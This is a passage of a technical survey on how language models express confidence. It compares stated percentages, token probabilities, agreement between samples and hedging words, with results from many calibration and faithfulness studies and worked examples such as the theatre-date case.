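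Tuning is one reason stated confidence is high. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their aligned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised the average stated confidence in all nine comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions, the average rose from 49% to 90% while accuracy stayed at 82%. This improved calibration, because the base model had been underconfident. But the aligned Llama's average confidence barely changed with the difficulty of the questions. It was between 90% and 92% on all three sets, while accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%.

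Proskurina and colleagues also found that the probabilities these aligned models assigned to the answer options were better calibrated than their stated numbers in every comparison except one, which was a tie. So for these smaller models, asking for a number was no better than reading the probabilities, when those were available.

Larger and newer models still have this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise them. Some fairly accurate models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. For example, on questions with four options, a random guesser that always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875,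 while a model that is right 75% of the time but always claims 100% scores 0.25. Two models beat the human who took the same test. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

### How the method of asking changes the result

Whether stated confidence beats token probability can depend on details of the comparison that few readers would notice. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token probability.

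The answer's token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when computed with only the question before it, and 0.757 when computed with the full prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so it looked clearly better in the first comparison and worse in the second. Which measure had the higher AUROC changed by more than chance could explain in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the number for calibration error was also 8. The average token probability rose from 15% with only the question to 73% with the full prompt. It was below the models' accuracy in most combinations at first, and above it in all of them with the full prompt.

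Stated confidence was also sensitive to wording. Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and had the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the models gave a correct answer 11 points more confidence when it was written in the dataset's standard form than when it was written as another accepted name for the same thing. They distinguished poorly between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, giving the correct answer only 6 points more on average. In 68% of the pairs, they gave the wrong answer equal or higher confidence.

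A model was slightly more confident in its own mistakes than in another model's mistakes on the same question, even though it was not told who had written them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a related effect in chat models, which were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. So asking a model "How sure are you of that?" after it answers is a biased check. Kim and Kang's main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that did not reason before answering, and stronger models may be better at spotting a wrong answer.

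### Stated confidence and the probabilities inside the model

If a model's stated confidence summarised its own probabilities, the two should rise and fall together. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 models on eight tasks with fixed sets of answers. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each rating with the probability the model assigned to the answer it chose.

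Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities and the ratings over each combination of model, task and prompt, and then correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.26 for base models and −0.005 for aligned models, so an aligned model with higher average probabilities on a task did not tend to give higher average ratings. Across individual questions, the ratings were still related to the probabilities, with an average correlation of about 0.17 for aligned models and 0.12 for base models, a difference that could be due to chance.

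A correlation of 0.17 is still weak, since one measure would account for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to aligned models often having probabilities near 100% and ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. The aligned models' ratings were also less well calibrated than those of base models, with an average error of 0.287 compared with 0.191. Tuning can distort the internal probabilities too, so they are not a standard of truth. A weak correlation shows that the two measures differ, but not which one is a better guide to errors.

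### What a model means by "very likely"

When a model states its confidence in words, people may take those words to mean a different level of confidence. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 expressions from psychology and decision research, averaging 336 ratings each. In the resulting table, "toss-up" stands for 50% and "definite" for 99%. The models' use of such expressions often differed substantially from the table. For example, models often used "possible" to express much less uncertainty than people associate with it.

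Duan and colleagues then used the human table to turn the words of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. For GPT-4o on SciQ, their AUROC was 5.6 points higher than that of semantic entropy. But on school maths problems, GPT-4o's numbers did worse than chance, meaning that it tended to use more confident words for wrong answers than for right ones. Correcting the scale cannot fix this, because it would not change the order of the answers.

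When a model's expressions of confidence rank its answers well, a table that converts each expression to the model's measured accuracy can make the stated probabilities much more accurate. Tian and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in 2023. On SciQ, the calibration error was 0.148 when they converted the expressions to probabilities using a survey of 123 people, and 0.028 when they used the model's actual accuracy for each expression on other questions. The ranking score hardly changed (0.835 and 0.828). A reader who gave the words their everyday meaning would therefore have ranked the answers about as well, but with less accurate probabilities.

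### How the scoring can decide the winner

Any comparison of stated confidence with sample agreement depends on the measure used, even after choosing between calibration and discrimination. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that changing a single technical setting could move a method from first place to last.

Their measure tracks accuracy as a system rejects its least confident answers. Each cut-off gives one point on a curve, showing the share of answers rejected and the accuracy of those that remain. The score is the area under this curve, which by convention ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects every answer. If a method produces only a few different confidence values, the points are far apart, and whoever calculates the score has to choose how to fill the gaps.

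For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. The curve has only two real points: 70% accuracy with nothing rejected and 100% with everything rejected. A straight line between them gives a score of 0.85, even though the confidence contains no information about which answers are right. If the curve stays at 70% until the next real cut-off, the score is 0.70, the same as for random rejection.

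Agreement between four samples can take only four values, so straight lines inflate its score most. With Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, agreement scored 0.808 and ranked first of five methods with straight lines, but scored 0.683 and ranked last with steps. Averaging the stated numbers from several samples ranked fourth with straight lines and first with steps. A method based on token probabilities scored 0.723 either way, because it produced so many different values that there were hardly any gaps between them. Stated confidence also did better than agreement on the study's other measures. A single stated number had an AUROC of 0.661 and a calibration error of 0.235, compared with 0.573 and 0.296 for agreement.

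Which signal does better can also depend on the measure, even for the same answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence did better on a test that keeps the most confident answers and counts the errors among them (0.30 against 0.44, where lower is better). With only 50 questions, either difference could be due to chance.

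### Results on short answers and calculations

In early tests on medical questions, physicians graded answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 to open-ended patient cases. Agreement across 15 samples generally separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, although Llama 3's diagnoses were an exception. Measuring agreement by comparing the answers' texts numerically separated them best, with an AUROC of up to 0.79 for diagnoses, but nearly all the similarity scores lay between 0.8 and 1.0, so they were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was right. Counting the matching answers separated right from wrong slightly less well but was much better calibrated.

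Hobelsberger and colleagues compared four methods on Llama 3.2 3B. Besides stated confidence, they tested the average similarity of five samples, the probability of the whole answer, and a hybrid called CoCoA. The hybrid multiplies two kinds of doubt,

U = −log P(answer) × (average dissimilarity to the other samples)

so an answer counts as doubtful only if the model gave it a low probability and also gave different answers in other samples. The table shows three of their four datasets. SQuAD asks questions about a passage that the model can read, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

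| Dataset and measure | Stated confidence | Agreement | Answer probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, calibration error | 0.309 | 0.134 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| TriviaQA, AUROC | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| SQuAD, calibration error | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| SQuAD, AUROC | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| GSM8K, calibration error | 0.335 | – | 0.104 | 0.081 |
| GSM8K, AUROC | 0.548 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

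On TriviaQA, agreement between samples beat stated confidence on both calibration error and discrimination. On SQuAD, stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error but barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 98%, not far from the 87% of answers that were right. On GSM8K, it averaged 99%, but 65% of answers were right.

CoCoA did best overall, but on the maths problems the answer's probability alone ranked answers better. The calibration figures for both methods call for some caution, because Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled the scores to fit the range found in each dataset. The columns also don't always cover the same answers. On TriviaQA, the model was right about 50% of the time in the tests of stated confidence and agreement, and 61% of the time in the other two.

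### Reasoning before giving a number

These results come mostly from models that answered quickly, and reasoning changes the comparison. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 questions, mainly factual or mathematical, and controlled how long it reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence percentage. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. For comparison, they calculated semantic entropy from ten answers given without reasoning.

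With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. With about 200 tokens of reasoning it reached 0.72, and with thousands of tokens it came close to semantic entropy's 0.88. On factual questions, 200 tokens were enough to reach 0.84, compared with 0.89 for semantic entropy. Reasoning hardly made the factual answers more accurate, so the improvement came from the model judging them better.

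Calibration improved less. After a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the average confidence was about 95% for right answers and still about 80% for wrong ones. That gap helps a reader decide which answers to check, but a reader who saw "80%" would not guess that this was the average for wrong answers.

Podolak and Verma argue that DeepSeek could not usefully gauge its own uncertainty until it had written out alternatives. In support, they gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it predict which answer DeepSeek would choose. The spread of these predictions predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, almost as high as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. But the reasoning also contained remarks such as "I'm pretty sure", so the second model may have read an assessment that DeepSeek had already made.

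*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* also provides evidence against the strong version of this argument, since it found an evaluation that forms while the model writes its answer. The two findings are compatible if that first evaluation is real but crude, and reasoning gives the model more to evaluate. Either way, a percentage attached to a quick answer deserves less trust than one that follows some reasoning.

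### Combining the two signals

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared the signals in three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They drew up to eight runs per question for each comparison. For stated confidence, they averaged the numbers from the runs that gave the most common answer. They also tested a simple hybrid, the average of that number and the share of runs that agreed:

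S = ½ · agreement + ½ · stated confidence

If two runs each state 90% confidence, the hybrid score is 0.95 when both answer "1911" and 0.70 when one answers "1911" and the other "1912". The table gives the AUROC for each method, averaged over models and question sets.

| Method | Maths | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
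| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid, eight runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, a single stated confidence did better than agreement between two runs, which can only show whether the two answers match. More runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In some subjects, agreement did better. On AIME, a set of 60 difficult competition problems, agreement between two runs scored 0.826, compared with 0.664 for a single stated confidence. On law questions, agreement between eight runs scored 0.668, compared with 0.594 for a single stated confidence.

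The hybrid gained more from a second run than either signal gained from seven extra ones, because the signals initially detect different errors. A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence may change on a second run, while a mistake repeated in both runs may be stated with only 60% confidence. Del and colleagues found that the two signals' rankings differed most with few runs and in maths, which is also where combining them helped most. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals counted.

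Reasoning also seems to move some of a model's uncertainty from the differences between runs into the text of each run. When Del and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b reason at length, agreement between runs was a much weaker signal than when the model reasoned briefly, even with the same total number of tokens, but stated confidence remained a strong signal. This may explain why agreement did better in older tests with models that answered immediately.

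Del and colleagues measured only discrimination and deliberately left out calibration, because neither signal's scale could be read directly as a probability. An answer with a hybrid score of 0.70 therefore ranks below one with 0.95, but the score does not mean that the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

### Training a model to give better numbers

Developers can train stated confidence directly, by penalising numbers that do not match the results. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model gives a confidence of c, the expected Brier penalty is

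p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c = p. For an answer that is right two-thirds of the time, claiming 67% costs about 0.22 and claiming 95% costs about 0.30. *ConfTuner* adapts this idea to generated text, so that training favours whichever number the model can write that is closest to the true probability.

Such training can change which answers come with a warning. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model stated high confidence in most of its errors before training and low confidence in most of its errors afterwards. The internal changes appeared mainly in the network's late layers, which suggests the model already had much of the information about its uncertainty and learned to express it better.

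The improvement also extends to scores that combine several runs. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the stated numbers from runs that agreed on an answer. Its training method, CalibSFT, cut the calibration error of that average from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in training. On other kinds of question the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, so the trained model's percentages were still far from reliable there.

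## Whether the words match the variation

Both signals can be tested against the right answers, but they can also be compared with each other. Suppose an assistant writes "The theatre opened in 1911" without any hedge, but gives a different year in four of its next ten samples. A reader who sees only the first answer can't tell that the others vary. Faithfulness is the agreement between how decisive a claim sounds and how consistently the model makes it across samples. Researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer.

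### Measuring faithfulness

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) gave every claim in an answer two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by the answer's wording. Confidence is the share of further samples that do not contradict the claim. For an answer with n claims A₁ to Aₙ,

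faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness(Aᵢ) − confidence(Aᵢ)|

If 12 of 20 further samples agree on 1911, the confidence is 0.6. A flat "1911" has a decisiveness of 1, so it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. "1911, 60% sure" scores 1.0. Too much hedging lowers the score just as much as too little, so "1911, but that's only 20% likely" also scores 0.6.

Yona and colleagues had Google's model Gemini Ultra rate how decisive each answer was and check the answer against 20 further samples. On 100 answers, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

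A simple average of these scores would favour models whose answers rarely vary, since an unhedged answer scores well whenever the samples agree. For the adjusted score, Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. An assistant that never hedges then scores about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline for wording that carries no information about confidence.

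That baseline is right for flat answers but too low for an assistant that hedges. If every answer has the same decisiveness d, the adjusted score is

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2

which is 0.5 when d = 1 but 0.75 when d = 0.5. An assistant that added "it's a toss-up" to every answer would score 0.75, although its hedges would not help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, but this holds only if the random choice is between complete certainty and complete denial. Levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score 0.67. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore mean only that an assistant hedges more often. A score has to exceed 0.75 before it shows, on its own, that the hedges follow the samples.

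### What prompting achieves

Yona and colleagues produced the first results by testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on PopQA, whose questions often concern obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which collects questions from real users. With an ordinary prompt, the adjusted scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57 because none of the models hedged. When prompted to hedge where uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 on the same set with worked examples. Every other result stayed below 0.60. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, since the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

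Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised them only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best wording for each set of questions.

In the MetaFaith method, a strong model writes an instruction that tells the assistant it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of suitable hedges. The assistant receives this instruction before every question. On PopQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's score to 0.75, from 0.57 with a simple request. The description of self-insight alone raised the score to 0.72, and the advice on hedging alone raised it to 0.69. Across all the question sets, the largest gain in a model's average score over no instruction was 0.30. Human judges preferred the resulting answers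 to those from a simple request 83% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also improved the measurement of decisiveness. On 300 answers with added hedges, the original method's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.21, while theirs correlated at 0.67. This casts some doubt on the 2024 results with hedging prompts, but little on the default scores, which came from answers without hedges. The newer study's confidence figures are harder to interpret because it took the 20 comparison answers from beam search, which collects highly probable texts instead of drawing them at random. The figures are therefore not quite shares of samples.

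### Whether models have their own code

A model might use hedges consistently but with unusual meanings. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers that the model repeats 80% of the time, and "I believe" accompanied answers that it repeats 50% of the time, a reader could learn what each hedge means. The measures above would not detect this consistency, because they are based on the ordinary human meanings of hedges.

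Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use different hedges for different levels of consistency. For each hedge, they calculated the average consistency of the sentences in which a model used it. These averages were close together. Within one set of questions, their standard deviation ranged from 8% of their mean for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29% for the model with the widest spread. If the average across Gemini's hedges were 80% consistency, a typical hedge would be only about six points away from that. The consistency of individual answers usually ranged from 0% to 100%, so the models had large differences in consistency to express.

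The meanings of hedges also shifted with the subject. When Liu and Cohan applied the average consistency for each of GPT-5's hedges to new questions, it was off by 0.11 within the same question set and by 0.26 on a different set. Most models appeared to rank their expressions in a similar order across sets, largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. Leaving out the unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore learn much more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they use.

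A MetaFaith-style instruction made the hedges less distinct in all four models Liu and Cohan tested with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13% of the mean. This fits the suspicion that MetaFaith's higher score comes partly from more hedging rather than better-placed hedging.

### Training the words to match the samples

Fine-tuning matches a model's hedges to the variation in its answers better than prompting does. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times, measured how far each answer agreed with the other nine, and added a matching hedge. They then trained the model on its own hedged answers. The procedure needs no answer key, because the hedges depend only on the samples.

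The hedges come from a table based on research into how people understand them. A consistency between 55% and 70% becomes "likely", between 20% and 30% "unlikely", and above 90% "certain". In the theatre example, the training would make the flat sampler similar to the stating sampler. It would answer "It is likely that the theatre opened in 1911" 60% of the time and "It is unlikely that the theatre opened in 1912" 30% of the time.

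The table below compares this training with the prompting methods on PopQA. The three studies used different judges and differed in how they measured some details, so small differences between their scores mean little. A model that always said "toss-up" would score 0.75.

| Method | Model | Ordinary prompt | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to hedge (Yona and colleagues) | Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 |
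| Request with examples (Yona and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| MetaFaith (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MetaFaith (Liu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning (Eikema and colleagues) | Tulu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning (Eikema and colleagues) | OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning (Eikema and colleagues) | OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The fine-tuned OLMo models scored only slightly above 0.75, but they did vary their hedges. The 13B version used the whole range of expressions. If it had assigned the same mix of hedges to its answers at random, it would have scored about 0.63, counting each hedge as the midpoint of its range. The remaining 0.15 comes from the match between its hedges and the variation in its samples.

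The match carried over to other questions, with scores of 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. It also held for randomly sampled answers (0.76), which are what a user normally sees. The training hardly changed how often the model gave each answer. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set and where the hedge appeared in the sentence.

Some of the resulting answers would puzzle a user. Eikema and colleagues expressed a consistency of 10% or less as "impossible", so a model can give an answer and label it impossible in the same sentence. OLMo 2 13B labeled 34% of its PopQA answers impossible and another 20% almost impossible. It was right on only 22% of these questions, so the low confidence was justified, but "I don't know" would have expressed it better.

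### An assistant that never varies

These methods all treat consistency across samples as the model's confidence, which causes problems when an assistant always gives the same answer. In the theatre example, for instance, all four assistants believe that 1911 is 60% likely, and that belief is well calibrated.

| Assistant | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Flat sampler | 0.46 |
| Stating sampler | 1.0 |
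| Flat repeater | 1.0 |
| Stating repeater | 0.6 |

The scores are sensible for the samplers. The flat sampler scores badly because its wording shows no doubt, while the stating sampler includes its confidence and scores perfectly. For the repeaters, the scores favour the wrong one. Both answer 1911 every time, so both have a confidence of 1. The flat repeater gets full marks for answering with no sign of doubt. The stating repeater would too if it dropped its warning, but it loses 0.4 for adding "60% sure", which is exactly how often it is right.

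The adjusted score does not solve the problem, because all of a repeater's answers fall into the top bin and it has none at other confidence levels to balance them.

Changing the temperature can also change the score without affecting what the model has learned. At a temperature of 1, this model answers 1911 in 60% of samples, and the words "60% sure" score 1.0. At 0.5, it answers 1911 in 78% of samples, and the same words score 0.82. At 0, it answers 1911 in every sample, and they score 0.6.

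Unanimous answers are common in real models. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to factual questions from three datasets. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time for 50% of the questions, and Gemma 3 27B did so for 71%. Many of those answers must have been right, and unhedged wording suits them. But the fine-tuning method would teach a model to call every unanimous answer "certain", including the wrong ones.

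The formula compares how likely the wording makes a claim sound with how often the model repeats that claim across samples. A semantically calibrated model repeats an answer about as often as such answers are right, so the same wording can match both the repetition rate and the accuracy. Preference tuning can make those two rates differ, and the assistant's wording can then match only one of them.

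### What defenders can reply

One defence, from Eikema and colleagues, is that earlier training is responsible for giving a model accurate beliefs, while their method only makes the model report them. They accept that the method does not prevent models from being "confidently wrong". On this view, the flat repeater's perfect score is acceptable, because the fault is the model's overconfidence in 1911. But this does not explain why the stating repeater should lose marks for an accurate warning.

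Faithfulness can be defended more modestly by dropping the claim that it measures belief. Kirchhof and colleagues note that by what a model "deems possible" they always mean the answers it could give if someone sampled it repeatedly. On this reading, faithfulness concerns what would happen if the user asked again, so "60% sure" is misleading from a repeater, which will give 1911 every time. This makes the definition consistent, but few users would read "60% sure" as a forecast of the assistant's next answer, because they want to know about the theatre.

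The formula also works with other measures of confidence. Yona and colleagues mention methods that use a model's internal representations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question. If such a method measured the repeater's confidence in its answer as 0.6, the stating repeater would correctly score 1.0 and the flat repeater 0.6. In practice, it is difficult to find a measure that stays meaningful after output collapse.

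Token probabilities could replace variation between samples as a measure of the model's uncertainty, but in aligned models they are often close to 100% too. Samples from the base model may be better calibrated, but the aligned model may have learned or lost facts during later training. A probe of the network's internal activity, like the one that estimated whether a model's forecasts were right, could reveal uncertainty that the samples no longer show. But researchers train such probes on questions with known answers, so a faithfulness score based on one would partly measure calibration and would lose the advantage of not needing correct answers.

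Liu and colleagues left other measures of confidence out of their main tests because, in early experiments, those measures agreed poorly with the models' wording. If researchers choose the measure that best fits the words, a close match is weaker evidence that the words reflect the model's actual confidence.

### Correcting the samples with the right answers

Another approach uses the samples as evidence but trains the model to state its confidence accurately. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. They used questions with known answers to convert this variation into a probability of error, then rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for stating a number close to that probability. After training, the model could state its number without further sampling.

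On trivia and Natural Questions, the expected calibration error fell from 42% to 7.2%, and the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82. A version that learned directly from right and wrong answers had a similar AUROC (0.83) but a calibration error of 15.7%. On school maths problems, which neither version had seen in training, the calibration error was 3.2% for the version that learned from samples and 33.3% for the other. The result is promising but not settled, because it comes from only one model.

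Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do something similar with words and leave the model unchanged. Their system estimates a confidence for an answer, for instance from the share of 20 samples that give that answer, and corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that readers would associate with the corrected figure, and a second model rewrites the answer with them.

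They also use "faithfulness" in a different sense, for how little the truth would surprise someone who had read the answer. They represent readers' impressions of an answer by a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is the confidence that readers take from the wording, and the sum α + β is larger when readers agree with each other. The truth then updates the curve, and the penalty is

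(α + β) × KL(updated curve ‖ original curve)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the curve had to change. The penalty is highest when readers agree that an answer sounds certain and it turns out to be wrong. In this sense, a flat repeater that is wrong 40% of the time is not faithful at all.

For questions like those used for the correction, the rewriting cut this penalty by up to 66% and the calibration error by up to 58%. Across the five open models that Yeh and colleagues tested, agreement between samples was the best starting signal overall. The team used three small language models as readers and had checked them against human ratings, but the effect on real readers may differ.

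Both methods would let an assistant that repeats the same answer while stating its doubt keep its warning. If unanimous answers were right 80% of the time, an assistant could mark them all as roughly 80% likely to be right. But when the method of Yeh and colleagues starts from agreement between samples, it gives every unanimous answer the same corrected figure. That figure would be accurate on average but wouldn't help users choose which of those answers to check.

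### Putting all the possible answers into one

The answer "1911, 60% sure" leaves out which other years make up the remaining 40%. A fuller answer, such as "Probably 1911, but it could be 1912, and there is a small chance of 1921", would show a user the alternatives without the need to draw many samples. *SelfReflect* tests whether models can write answers like this.

The test measures whether a summary of a model's sampled answers is as informative as the answers themselves. Kirchhof and colleagues draw 50 answers from a model, then draw another and blank out one word, as in "The theatre opened in ___". A second language model predicts the missing word twice, once from the summary alone and once from the 50 answers alone. If the summary is good, the two sets of predicted probabilities will be nearly the same. If it mentions only 1911 when the samples also give other years, the second model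 will assign 1911 too high a probability. Adding 1935, which never appears in the samples, will raise the probability of that year. The score is the average distance between the two predictions over many blanked words, answers and questions, so lower is better.

The measure can detect quite small faults. In 93% of cases, it rated a good summary better than one that left out some possibilities or details. When people chose between summaries, the measure's agreement with the majority choice was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the agreement of 0.72 between individual people.

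The table gives the scores of four models, in thousandths and averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Model | Most likely answer only | Asked to list possibilities | Asked to reason first, then list | Given 20 of its own samples to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

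When these models had to describe the possibilities unaided, they scored no better than if they had given only their most likely answer, and usually scored worse. Four models trained to reason at length did no better. Almost all the models improved when shown their own samples. The scores have no natural scale, but on one part of the data, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model itself scored 88. The models can therefore summarise their samples but can't work out what the samples would contain without drawing them. Drawing and summarising 20 samples took about 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single answer.

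Training did not remove the need for samples. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries, and its score improved on the training questions but not on new ones. By contrast, the models that Eikema and colleagues trained did learn to hedge on new questions. Summarizing is harder because a hedge requires only an estimate of how firmly the model holds its answer, while a summary also requires the other answers it would have given. This difference may also explain why long reasoning made DeepSeek's stated confidence much more useful in Podolak and Verma's experiments but didn't help models summarize their answers. Reasoning can produce enough alternatives to lower a percentage without producing the ones the model would actually give.

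The paper first appeared in May 2025. The February 2026 revision keeps the negative result and describes it as applying to modern models "across the board", although the 20 models tested are now well behind the strongest ones.

The lists that models write unaided are only loosely related to their samples. Qwen2.5 72B's summary listed several possibilities about 85% of the time when its samples contained several different answers, and about 67% of the time when all the samples agreed.

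Those superfluous possibilities raise the repeater problem again. A model that always answers 1911 but adds "it could also be 1912" gets a worse score, because 1912 never appears in its samples. But the addition may be useful, since a summary that matches the samples less closely can include the correct answer more often. It may even draw on knowledge that tuning has removed from the samples. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 72B's unaided summaries after reasoning included the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 71% for its single most likely answer and 76% for summaries of its samples. The gain over the single answer is small, and a list has more chances to include the correct answer than one guess does.

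#### When less variation does not mean less information

On open-ended questions, aligned models may put into one response what base models spread over several. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 50 requests for advice or opinions, drawing five responses to each.

On the disputed questions, the chat version's responses were about eleven times as long as the base version's and much more similar to each other. The average vocabulary overlap between two responses was 0.36 for the chat version and 0.17 for the base version. The base version mostly answered "yes" or "no", and its five responses to a question often took different sides. The chat version more often presented both sides, and did so consistently.

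For requests for advice or opinions, Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether the chat version's response covered the content of each base response, and how helpful that base response was. Base responses whose content the chat version left out tended to be unhelpful, such as fragments of computer code. Much of the variety that seemed lost was therefore either unhelpful or still present in the chat version's single, longer response.

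On disputed questions, less disagreement between samples can be good for the reader. If a model responds "The evidence is mixed" every time and gives the arguments on each side, its semantic entropy is zero, but anyone who reads one response learns that the matter is in dispute. This happens less often with short factual questions, where an answer of "1911" doesn't show that 1912 was also a possible answer, however consistently the assistant repeats it. Presenting both sides also differs from stating a confidence, because a response that gives two views equal space doesn't show whether the model would have chosen one of them nine times out of ten.

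## What a user can see

Researchers can measure disagreement between answers by drawing many samples, but a person using a chat assistant normally sees only one. If the assistant answers "1911" without stating its confidence, the user can't tell from that answer whether it would give a different year if asked again.

A user who sees only one answer may also be unable to tell how little a model's answers vary. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Elara Voss", a name that language models choose for invented characters far more often than one would expect. Someone who asks for one character and gets an Elara has no reason to find the name odd unless they compare it with the names other people got.

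### What asking again reveals

To see a disagreement, a user has to get another sample. That means asking again, pressing the button that regenerates an answer, opening an alternative draft where the service offers one, or comparing notes with someone who asked the same thing. If a model gives its possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that k independent samples include at least two different answers is

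1 − Σ pᵢᵏ

The table gives this chance for the theatre question, for two more lopsided splits and for a model whose answers have collapsed.

| Times asked | 60/30/10 split | 80/20 split | 95/5 split | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 76% | 48% | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% | 23% | 0% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 40% | 0% |

If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, a user would have to ask about 50 times to have the same chance of seeing a disagreement as they get by asking the theatre question five times. That would hardly matter if the model were calibrated, because its usual answer would be right 95% of the time. But after preference tuning, a model can give the same answer 95% of the time and be right much less often.

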